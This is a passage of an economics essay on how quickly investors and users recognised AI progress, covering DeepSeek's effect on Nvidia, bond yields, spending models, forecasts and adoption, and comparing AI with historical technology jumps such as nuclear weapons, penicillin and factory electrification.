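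Part of the steeper slope probably came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which had started as a very small part of training. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as the main training stage for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. For Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between 10% and 100%. Developers could multiply the compute for this stage several times without buying many more chips, much as they had done with language models before 2020. Such rapid scaling could not last long, but the index had not slowed by June 2026, when the record was within a point of the reasoning line. No record after o1-mini had been more than two points above the line, which is about seven weeks of progress at the new rate.

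### DeepSeek and Nvidia's share price

DeepSeek also provides an unusually precise measure of how fast investors react, because the technical news and the fall in Nvidia's share price both have exact dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and reports a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method |
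| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, which takes almost $600 billion off the company's value |

Investors appeared to fear that developers who could train good models so cheaply would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The evidence for cheap training had been public for a month. V3 already scored higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index and about two points below the best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek had stated when it released V3 that the reported cost covered only the final training run, excluding earlier experiments and staff.

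R1 did add to the evidence from V3. V3 had matched ordinary models when OpenAI already had o1, whereas R1 came within three points of o1 a month after o1's full release. Epoch AI's (2026) review of 2025 cites R1 as an example of Chinese models closing in on American ones that were only months old. An investor could reasonably have waited for R1 before concluding that DeepSeek was a serious competitor. Measured from R1's release, the lag is one week rather than one month.

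New technical facts do not easily explain even that week. The American stock market was open for four days between R1's release and the fall, and Nvidia's shares ended the week higher than they began it. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and press coverage multiplied. Investors learned that ordinary users liked the product. They also learned that other investors were worried, which was reason enough to sell quickly, whatever R1 implied about chips.

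Investors may also have been wrong to sell, in which case the fall in share prices measures how long they took to notice DeepSeek, not how long they took to understand it. Training costs had been falling for years. Meta's copy of GPT-3, made two years after the original, had cost about a seventh as much. Reasoning models also need more computing power per question than ordinary models because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. OpenAI had published results showing that scores rose with thinking time four months before the sell-off.

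Nvidia's shares closed at about $143 on the Friday before the fall and at $118 on the Monday. They were back at about $140 by 20 February. In early April they fell below $100, when new American tariffs pushed down most share prices, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The recovery does not prove the January sellers wrong, because so much other news affected the price. Spending on data centres is better evidence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their capital spending by about two thirds in 2025, although cheaper training was expected to reduce demand for chips that year.

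## How far investors and users had caught up by late 2026

The largest technology companies planned to spend several times as much on data centres and equipment in 2026 as they had in 2022. They had clearly recognised some of AI's potential by then, but their budgets don't show whether they were still spending too little or had begun to spend too much. Nobody can measure the remaining lag directly, and the indirect evidence from interest rates, economic models, old forecasts and usage records conflicts.

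### Interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates, meaning what lenders earn after inflation, would rise sharply if investors expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to cause human extinction, since savings would then be worthless.

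In a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + growth in consumption

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. If impatience is 1%, consumption growth is 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises world growth above 30% a year. If everybody were certain that growth would jump to 30% in 15 years, the rate on a 30-year bond would be 17%, the average of 15 years at 3% and 15 years at 31%.

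Uncertainty greatly weakens this effect. The bond pays the same amount whether or not growth explodes, but the payment is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich, so its price today depends almost entirely on how likely growth is to stay ordinary. The table applies the same assumptions to investors who are less sure.

| Probability that growth jumps to 30% in 15 years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
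|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded about 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Investors evidently did not think explosive growth was nearly certain, or the yield would have been higher. But the yield does not rule out that they gave it a one-in-ten chance, because nobody knows the normal level of real rates to within a third of a percentage point.

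Chow and colleagues wrote in the forum post that became their paper that low interest rates could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were radically underestimating how soon it would arrive. The second would be a recognition lag among bond investors, but the level of rates cannot show which explanation is right.

Changes in interest rates around AI news might show more. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the release of new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

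The calculation was repeated 5,000 times with random dates to test whether chance could explain the fall. Changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, and 13% of the time for 30 days on either side. Both figures allow for the number of different bonds tested.

The pattern is stronger when the releases are separated by what people seem to have learned from them. Yields fell clearly around the 17 release dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. Yields changed much less around the other 13, when the expected date moved further away. The first version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. The fall around encouraging releases also appears in 2025, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of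 dates.

Yields fell on good news about AI, although in theory they should have risen. In the simplest model, this implies that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Improvements in AI are unlikely to have made investors that pessimistic about growth, although other news between the releases may have offset part of the effect.

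Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even as expected growth rises. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen if AI enriches the owners of risky assets but makes the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer. The newly rich may also save much of their gains in safe bonds. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay, so investors might accept a lower return for holding it.

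If any of these explanations is right, low interest rates are weak evidence of how much growth investors expect. The stronger finding is that releases of AI models seem to affect bonds with no direct connection to AI, which would be odd if investors were ignoring the technology. The study also ends in December 2025, before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

### What a well-informed investor would spend

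Another approach is to calculate the best level of spending and compare it with the actual level. Epoch AI built a model for this, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and do each of them on a larger scale. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of everyone's present and future consumption.

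*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter study spent $381 billion that year, about 1.5% as much.

The model's figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Spending $25 trillion would be worthwhile even if it brought full automation of that work forward by only about six months. The planner also knows in advance how much computing full automation requires, and counts every benefit to society as a return on the investment.

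Potlogea and Ho tested both assumptions. The 2025 figure hardly changed when they made the planner ignore most of the benefits that AI developers cannot capture. When they also added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, the optimal level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. Doubts about automation therefore explain some of the gap between the model and real spending, but most of the gap remains.

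In the same simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The investment figure is similarly doubtful because it comes from the same calculation. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the gap, but suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, worry about the cost of robots, follow other investors, or see a flaw in the model. Golub points out in a review that the planner's choice is not a prediction of what a market would do.

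Investors could not have put most of the $25 trillion to immediate use. Packaging and memory were already scarce in 2025, so nobody could have bought 60 times as many AI chips that year. Much of the extra money would have had to go into factories and research that take years to pay off. At most, the model is evidence that companies should have started expanding chip supply much earlier.

Wachter and Wachter take the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as given and calculate how productive AI must have become to justify it.

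1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.
2. They will spend about $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. The 2026 part of this is mostly the companies' own forecast, and the 2027 part is an estimate.
3. The best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, a company adds enough in the first year to own m times as much as before, then replaces what it loses in the next three.

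The third step gives

m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old equipment that survives the first year, and the 1.75 covers the new stock and three years of replacing a quarter of it. The companies are therefore spending as if productivity in their AI business had risen 2.7-fold. The real figure should be higher, because much of the equipment is bought late and loses less value by the end of 2027. A year-by-year tally of the purchases shows the companies ending up with about 3.5 times as much equipment as before.

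In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment Productivity Growth and the Economics*, Jessica Wachter describes the companies as "playing catch up" with a boom that has essentially already happened. The model assumes that productivity jumps before 2024 and that the companies spend the next four years responding, a delay much like a recognition lag and a build lag combined.

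The calculation assumes that the companies are not wasting their money, so it cannot show whether they are right. It does show how far their actions differ from many economists' forecasts. In the model, even if AI productivity never jumps again, AI adds about 5% to American output by 2030, roughly ten times the estimates based on individual work tasks. One more jump of the same size would raise this to 20%, and two more to 58%. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years, but they chose that probability to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the spending.

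Their results also make low interest rates less surprising. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people save more when they are unsure of the future.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are easier to check than beliefs inferred from prices or spending. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

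| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current monthly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
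| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| First solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Forecasts of revenue were much closer, with superforecasters about five months late. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were almost 30 years late on mathematics.

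Three of the rows concern mathematics or programming, where reasoning training has worked especially well, so the rows are not independent evidence. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or total output by 2026. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was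 earning about $65 billion.

Todd's explanation for his early mistakes is a first-hand account of a recognition lag. In early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged test scores by percentage points, although progress was steadier on a logarithmic scale. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. If the faster trend began between April and September 2024, Todd, a well-informed optimist, took 15 to 20 months to accept it fully.

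Todd risked little by forecasting halfway between the two trends, but the same caution is expensive for a company that builds data centres. If demand grew with AI ability, a company that planned this way in early 2025 would have had too little capacity when its buildings opened in 2027. The forecasting record suggests that investors were still behind in 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because by then many of them had seen the same results and raised their budgets.

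### What people do with released models

Underused models differ from idle chips or untried methods because the developer has already paid for the model and the customer only has to change how they work. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between people who take full advantage of AI and everybody else. It estimates that a typical heavy user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high use of ChatGPT, some use three times as much per person as others, and income alone does not explain the difference.

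OpenAI sells these models, so it has a reason to describe light use as a problem. Someone asking for a recipe does not need seven times as much reasoning. A better test would compare people who do similar work with similar models but differ in how far they have adapted to them.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, an OpenAI program that carries out tasks such as editing files and running software instead of only answering questions. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for their work. Use outside the company is lower and more uneven, though the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

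AI use at OpenAI also grew among employees who were not programmers. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. If lawyers elsewhere could work the same way, they could still use AI much more than they did. But the amount of text does not measure the value of the work, and OpenAI's employees have expert colleagues to help them and strong encouragement to use the company's products.

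Public and business use of AI was catching up quickly from a low level. About 49% of American adults used AI chatbots by August 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December as seven months earlier.

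Ethan Mollick, a management professor, goes much further, arguing in *The Overhang* (2026) that the models available in September were already enough to transform large parts of the economy and could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. His examples, such as turning a 1977 text adventure into a three-dimensional game, show what one skilled user can make but not how much an ordinary firm would earn.

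*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, November 2026) reports what executives said about companies that had adopted AI aggressively. Nearly all of them had a few teams of two or three people who had become 10 to 100 times more productive within a year, but the companies as a whole had not. The small teams finished projects faster than other departments could respond, and arguments followed over who was responsible for what. Mollick blames this partly on tools designed for one person at a time, so a firm with 10,000 users has 10,000 private accounts.

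These are executives' impressions, and multiples as large as 100 are hard to believe without measurements. They still suggest that recognition is no longer the main cause of the delay. The executives had seen what AI could do and had paid for it, but had not worked out how to reorganise their companies around it. This is closer to a build lag, which more publicity about AI would do little to shorten.

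The delay can be short when no reorganisation is necessary, as a case from mathematics shows. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's newest model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Only weeks earlier, betting markets had put the date of a proof at 2035. The proof used a new model, so it isn't evidence that older models were capable of it, but it does show that one expert could turn a new ability into a major result before most people had adjusted their expectations.

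### Whether spending has overshot

Slow adoption also supports the opposite worry, that companies have built too much. Capabilities earn nothing until customers use them, and the equipment ages in the meantime. At Wachter and Wachter's rate of 25% a year, a chip bought in 2026 will have lost about two thirds of its value by 2030. By then, customers who needed four years to reorganise will be paying for newer chips.

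Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a return of 15% a year on equipment this risky. With the 25% annual loss of value included, each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. On their spending figures, the five companies will own about $1.4 trillion of equipment at the end of 2026, some $810 billion more than before the boom. That additional equipment would have to earn about $320 billion a year.

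OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July, and only part of it went to the owners of data centres. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the five companies also use their equipment for search, advertising and shopping, and rent it to many other customers. AI revenue had also grown faster than forecasters expected. But the investment pays off only if that growth continues for several more years.

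Investors have made this mistake before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of American output. The five companies' AI investment equalled about 1.2% of output in 2025 and, on their forecasts, 2.4% in 2026, although some of that money is spent abroad.

Companies can also overspend without being wrong about the technology. If each expects to win most of the market and builds for it, together they build too much. To see how much of the spending this could explain, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. Amazon's spending would still imply that its productivity had doubled, and Oracle's that its productivity had risen sixfold, so competition alone does not account for the boom. But if only one or two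 of the companies did survive, much of the equipment might never earn back its cost. Wachter and Wachter add that managers can also underspend, out of caution or a wish to protect a monopoly.

Oracle has the least room for error. It had revenue of about $67 billion in its 2026 financial year and expects $90 billion in the next. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will spend $105 billion on data centres and equipment in that second year. This would give Oracle negative free cash flow, meaning that its business would bring in less cash than it invests. In February 2026, Oracle announced a plan to raise $50 billion. It can keep building at this pace only while lenders and shareholders expect its customers' demand for AI to keep growing.

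## Technologies outside AI that were taken up late

It is too early to say how the AI spending of 2026 will turn out, but for older technologies there are records of what happened after they were taken up. AI Impacts, whose measure put AlexNet three to six years ahead of its trend, also applied that measure to technologies from pyramids to missiles. Its results show how often large jumps occur, while individual histories can show whether a late start contributed to them.

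### How often jumps occurred

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 fields. Twenty of the trends contained at least one advance more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Twelve contained one that was more than a century ahead and clearly outside the earlier pattern. Ten events produced all of these clear, century-long leads:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship Great Eastern
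- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

These proportions overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends in which somebody already suspected one. It calls its figures a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who had helped AI Impacts, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general list of the history of technology. Sempere judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big jump at some point, and guessed that about 4 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' strictest test. Sempere made these judgments quickly, mostly from reading one encyclopedia entry per technology. AI Impacts had already measured seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably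 shown a big jump, and had confirmed three. If that share held for all 12, about 5 of the 50 (10%) would pass.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and 14 of those did so at a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The two are linked partly because the first record on a much steeper path can already be more than ten years ahead of the old path, which makes it a jump. Even so, 14 of the 20 trends with a jump changed speed sharply at a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without a jump changed speed sharply at all.

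AI Impacts also found more jumps in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in everything else, with averages of 4.6 and 0.7 per trend. It found none in its three measures of overall value, though overall value was also the hardest thing to measure. An engineer with a willing backer can push one feature much further than customers need. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend, assuming ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, and about forty years passed before anybody built a larger ship.

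### Dates for five technologies

The table applies the five types of date used for AI to three technologies that jumped and two that did not. Many of the dates are approximate.

| Technology | Feasible | Demonstrated | Recognised | Funded | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | After the discovery of fission in 1938 | 1945 | About 1939 | 1942 | 1945 |
| High-temperature superconductors | Unknown | 1986 | 1983, by two physicists | 1983 | 1987 |
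| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1858 at the earliest | 1858, by the first cable | 1858 by its promoter, 1864 by investors | 1864 | 1866 |
| Penicillin | Between 1928 and 1940 | 1940, in mice | 1940 to 1941 | 1942 to 1943 | 1944 |
| Electric motors in factories | 1880s for small users, later for large ones | 1883 | Mid-to-late 1890s | 1890s to 1920s | About 80% of factory power by 1929 |

### Nuclear weapons

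In 1940 no explosive was twice as strong as TNT for its weight. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as strong by 1960. Explosives had previously taken about a thousand years to double in strength twice. The first nuclear bombs added about eleven doublings at once, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years when the earlier trend is estimated in other ways.

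Most physicists began to think nuclear weapons plausible in about 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. They did not see the possibility earlier because the physics was new. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, no one had considered the investment and rejected it. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national output. The American government set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, so the recognition lag was about three years.

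Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the size of the jump mainly to physics. A kilogram of uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so even a very wasteful bomb would be far stronger than any chemical explosive. A bomb also needs a critical mass, the amount of material required to sustain a chain reaction. Engineers therefore could not start with a nuclear explosive slightly better than TNT and improve it over several decades.

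A reader of that article objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT, though it was small enough to be far stronger than TNT for its weight. A critical mass therefore sets no strict minimum for the total force of an explosion. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium probably also discouraged the Americans from building a series of weak prototypes.

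The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. Grace puts this at roughly 1% of America's output in 1943, spread over several years. Enriching uranium by several methods at once took up around half of the cost, and other countries later built bombs for much less, so the Americans were paying largely for speed. With less money, they would probably have built a similar bomb later, rather than a weaker one at the same time.

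Early nuclear bombs brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT, both in 2014 dollars. Including the cost of developing the bomb raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The jump was real for an air force that needed to destroy a city with one aircraft, but the cost of explosive energy does not reflect that advantage.

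### Superconductors and a mistaken limit

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Researchers first observed this in 1911, in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). They then found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 a theory explained the effect, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

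The physicists Bednorz and Müller switched from the usual metal alloys to oxides in 1983, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. The record was only modestly above the trend, but the material was a surprise. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year. That gain of about 60 kelvin equaled about 146 years of progress at the old rate, close to the 140-year lead AI Impacts reports. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Over the longer period that AI Impacts examined, the pace rose to 5.7 kelvin a year.

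Strictly speaking, this was a late discovery rather than a recognition lag, because before 1986 nobody knew of a material to invest in. But the supposed limit gave researchers a reason not to look for one. If somebody could have made and tested such ceramics as early as 1957, the mistake delayed the discovery by up to 26 years. The delay could be much shorter, since chemists had thousands of candidate compounds and no theory for predicting which would work.

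Unlike the atomic bomb, this jump did not need an enormous project. Once Bednorz and Müller had shown which family of materials to try, other laboratories could test variations quickly. The most surprising step, from alloys to ceramics, barely raised the record temperature. The century-long lead came from the easier step that followed, so someone who tracked only the record would have noticed the more important switch to ceramics a year late.

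### The second transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, messages between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. That year, the American businessman Cyrus Field laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. It took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and its insulation failed after a few weeks. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But for short messages, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

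Field wanted to try again immediately, but the public had lost confidence, and he could not raise the capital until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. Field formed another company, and in 1866 the ship Great Eastern laid a cable that lasted. The eight-year gap consisted of about six years without funding and two years of building, including the failed attempt.

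The investors were not obviously wrong to wait. Three attempts by the end of 1858 had produced one cable, which showed that messages could cross the ocean but also that the cable carrying them might fail. Repairing it would have meant raising it from the Atlantic floor. A better cable may also have needed engineering that was not ready in 1858, in which case the recognition lag was shorter than six years.

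The second cable was another 1,335 years ahead of trend. Grace doubts that the timing of Field's efforts much affected the size of either jump. The alternative was still a ship travelling at about 14 knots, and any good cable would have been far faster, whether it opened in 1860 or 1866. A cable also can't carry messages until it reaches the other side, so the record could not rise gradually as crews laid it.

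Neither jump appears on a broader measure. AI Impacts multiplied the amount of information each telecommunications system could carry by the distance it covered, and found no lead of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The Atlantic cables extended a technology that had been improving on land for years.

### Penicillin after a twelve-year wait

Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 that a mould produced a substance, penicillin, that killed bacteria, but he thought it suitable only for infections on the body's surface. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, working at Oxford, pursued it as an injected drug. They showed in 1940 that it protected mice from deadly bacteria, and treated their first patient in February 1941. This looks like a recognition lag of about twelve years, although part of that time may have been spent learning how to purify the drug.

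Production was then the main obstacle. In March 1942, American doctors used half of the country's penicillin supply on one patient, and by June they had enough to treat only ten patients. Doctors recovered the drug from patients' urine to reuse it. In July 1943 the War Production Board planned mass distribution to troops, and manufacturers had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy in 1944.

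In *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), AI Impacts looked for a jump in progress against syphilis, which doctors first treated with penicillin in 1943. Reported American cases fell by around 80% over fifteen years, but the largest single change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the previous rate. Deaths fell fastest in around 1940, before penicillin was available, and that fall equalled five years of progress. A national campaign of testing and treatment, launched in 1938, may explain some of that fall.

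Penicillin also had an effective predecessor. Doctors had treated syphilis since 1910 with an arsenic compound known as the "magic bullet", later combined with bismuth. More than 90% of patients who finished this treatment recovered, and early penicillin did no better among those who received it. But the older treatment took about a year and could be dangerous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it.

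A measure that included those who gave up would therefore make penicillin look much better. If 90% of the quarter who finished the old course recovered, it cured about 23% of those who started it. Penicillin's reported success rates were roughly three to four times as high, at 60% to 85%. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, estimated that a fourfold improvement might have been worth at least thirty years of progress, but found too little data to check. The studies also defined success in different ways. The evidence that penicillin brought no jump in progress is therefore strong for cases and deaths, but not for the share of patients a doctor could expect to cure. It is also weak evidence about diseases that had no "magic bullet".

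### Electric motors in factories

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected these to the machines. The whole network had to turn all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American manufacturers replaced it in stages:

1. They put a large electric motor in place of the steam engine but kept the shafts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms.
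2. They divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a short shaft.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor in 1883. The table shows how slowly the use of electric motors spread, based on horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | All factory power (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
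|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 15 | 5,939 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 494 | 10,988 | 4.5% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,062 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 28,397 | 55% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 41,122 | 82% |

Other estimates differ slightly but also show that electric motors took decades to replace steam. Devine puts the share at 78% in 1929, and Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, starts from 10% in 1900.

Only some of this delay was a recognition lag. Manufacturers at first treated a motor as another kind of engine, and began to see its other uses only in the mid-to-late 1890s, more than ten years after its first use. But steam was still cheaper for large plants in 1891. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the change gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when electricity prices fell substantially relative to other prices. Until the 1920s,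 scrapping a working steam-powered factory was often unprofitable.

The largest gains also required a new building. With a motor on each machine, a factory no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy shafts, or several floors arranged around one engine. Its owner could put the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Someone who understood all this in 1900 would still have had to pay for a new factory and learn to run it.

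Damron nevertheless found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those who did not. The firms with the most to gain may have electrified first, so this does not prove that the others should have followed sooner.

In 1990, Paul David used the slow spread of electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In a later study, David and Wright find that output from the same labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute part of the faster growth to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had pushed up wages and led firms to hire more carefully.

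Whether the 1920s count as a jump depends on how often productivity is measured. Manufacturing productivity rose 76% over the decade, which would have taken about 57 years at the old trend of 1% a year. Measured once a decade, it therefore jumped 47 years ahead of trend. If growth was even, each year added less than five years to that lead, so the people running the factories would have seen a gradual rise.

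### What distinguished the jumps

The next table lists the five technologies from the shortest recognition lag to the longest, counting the mistaken belief about superconductors as a lag.

| Technology | Approximate lag | Largest lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 3 years | 7,000 years (force for a given weight) |
| Second telegraph | Up to 6 years | 1,335 years (speed of a short message) |
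| Electric motors | 10 to 15 years | Under 5 years (productivity in a single year) |
| Penicillin | About 12 years | 5 years (syphilis deaths, before the drug was available) |
| Superconductors | Up to 26 years | 140 years (temperature) |

In the five well-known cases, the largest jump followed the shortest lag, and two of the three longest lags were followed by no jump. A long lag is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump, but five cases are too few to show that it makes one less likely.

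Thresholds explain more of the delays. A nuclear chain reaction needs enough fissile material, and a transatlantic cable is useless until it spans the ocean. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner, but could not fly far. Aircraft improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. The first one with enough range, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner and put the record more than 300 years ahead of its earlier trend. In such cases unused capability builds up visibly, and someone who tracked the range of aircraft as well as the speed of ships could have seen the jump coming.

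A concentrated project helped with the bomb and the cable because half the effort would have produced almost nothing useful. The superconductors needed neither such a project nor a known physical minimum. In all three cases, one working example could raise the output. A single ceramic sample could set a new temperature record, whereas motors could raise American manufacturing output only as thousands of owners each rebuilt a factory. Penicillin was somewhere in between. Doctors could use it without rebuilding their hospitals, but manufacturers had to learn to make it in quantity, and deaths could fall only as patients received it.

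The comparison is not entirely fair, because it judges the bomb by what one device could do and electric motors by how widely manufacturers used them. The first good motor may have been a sudden, large improvement in some feature that nobody has measured. Nuclear weapons would also have started slowly if measured by their share of the world's explosives, since the United States had built only nine atomic bombs by the middle of 1946, with a combined force of about 180,000 tons of TNT.

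## Why capable actors wait before funding unfamiliar returns

The investors who would not pay for a second Atlantic cable may have been right to wait. AI developers and investors have also waited when they had the money. Economists have described several reasons to wait, some of which apply even to a firm that judges a new technology correctly. Each reason implies that the firm should stop waiting under different conditions, so the AI cases can help distinguish between the reasons.

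### The value of waiting

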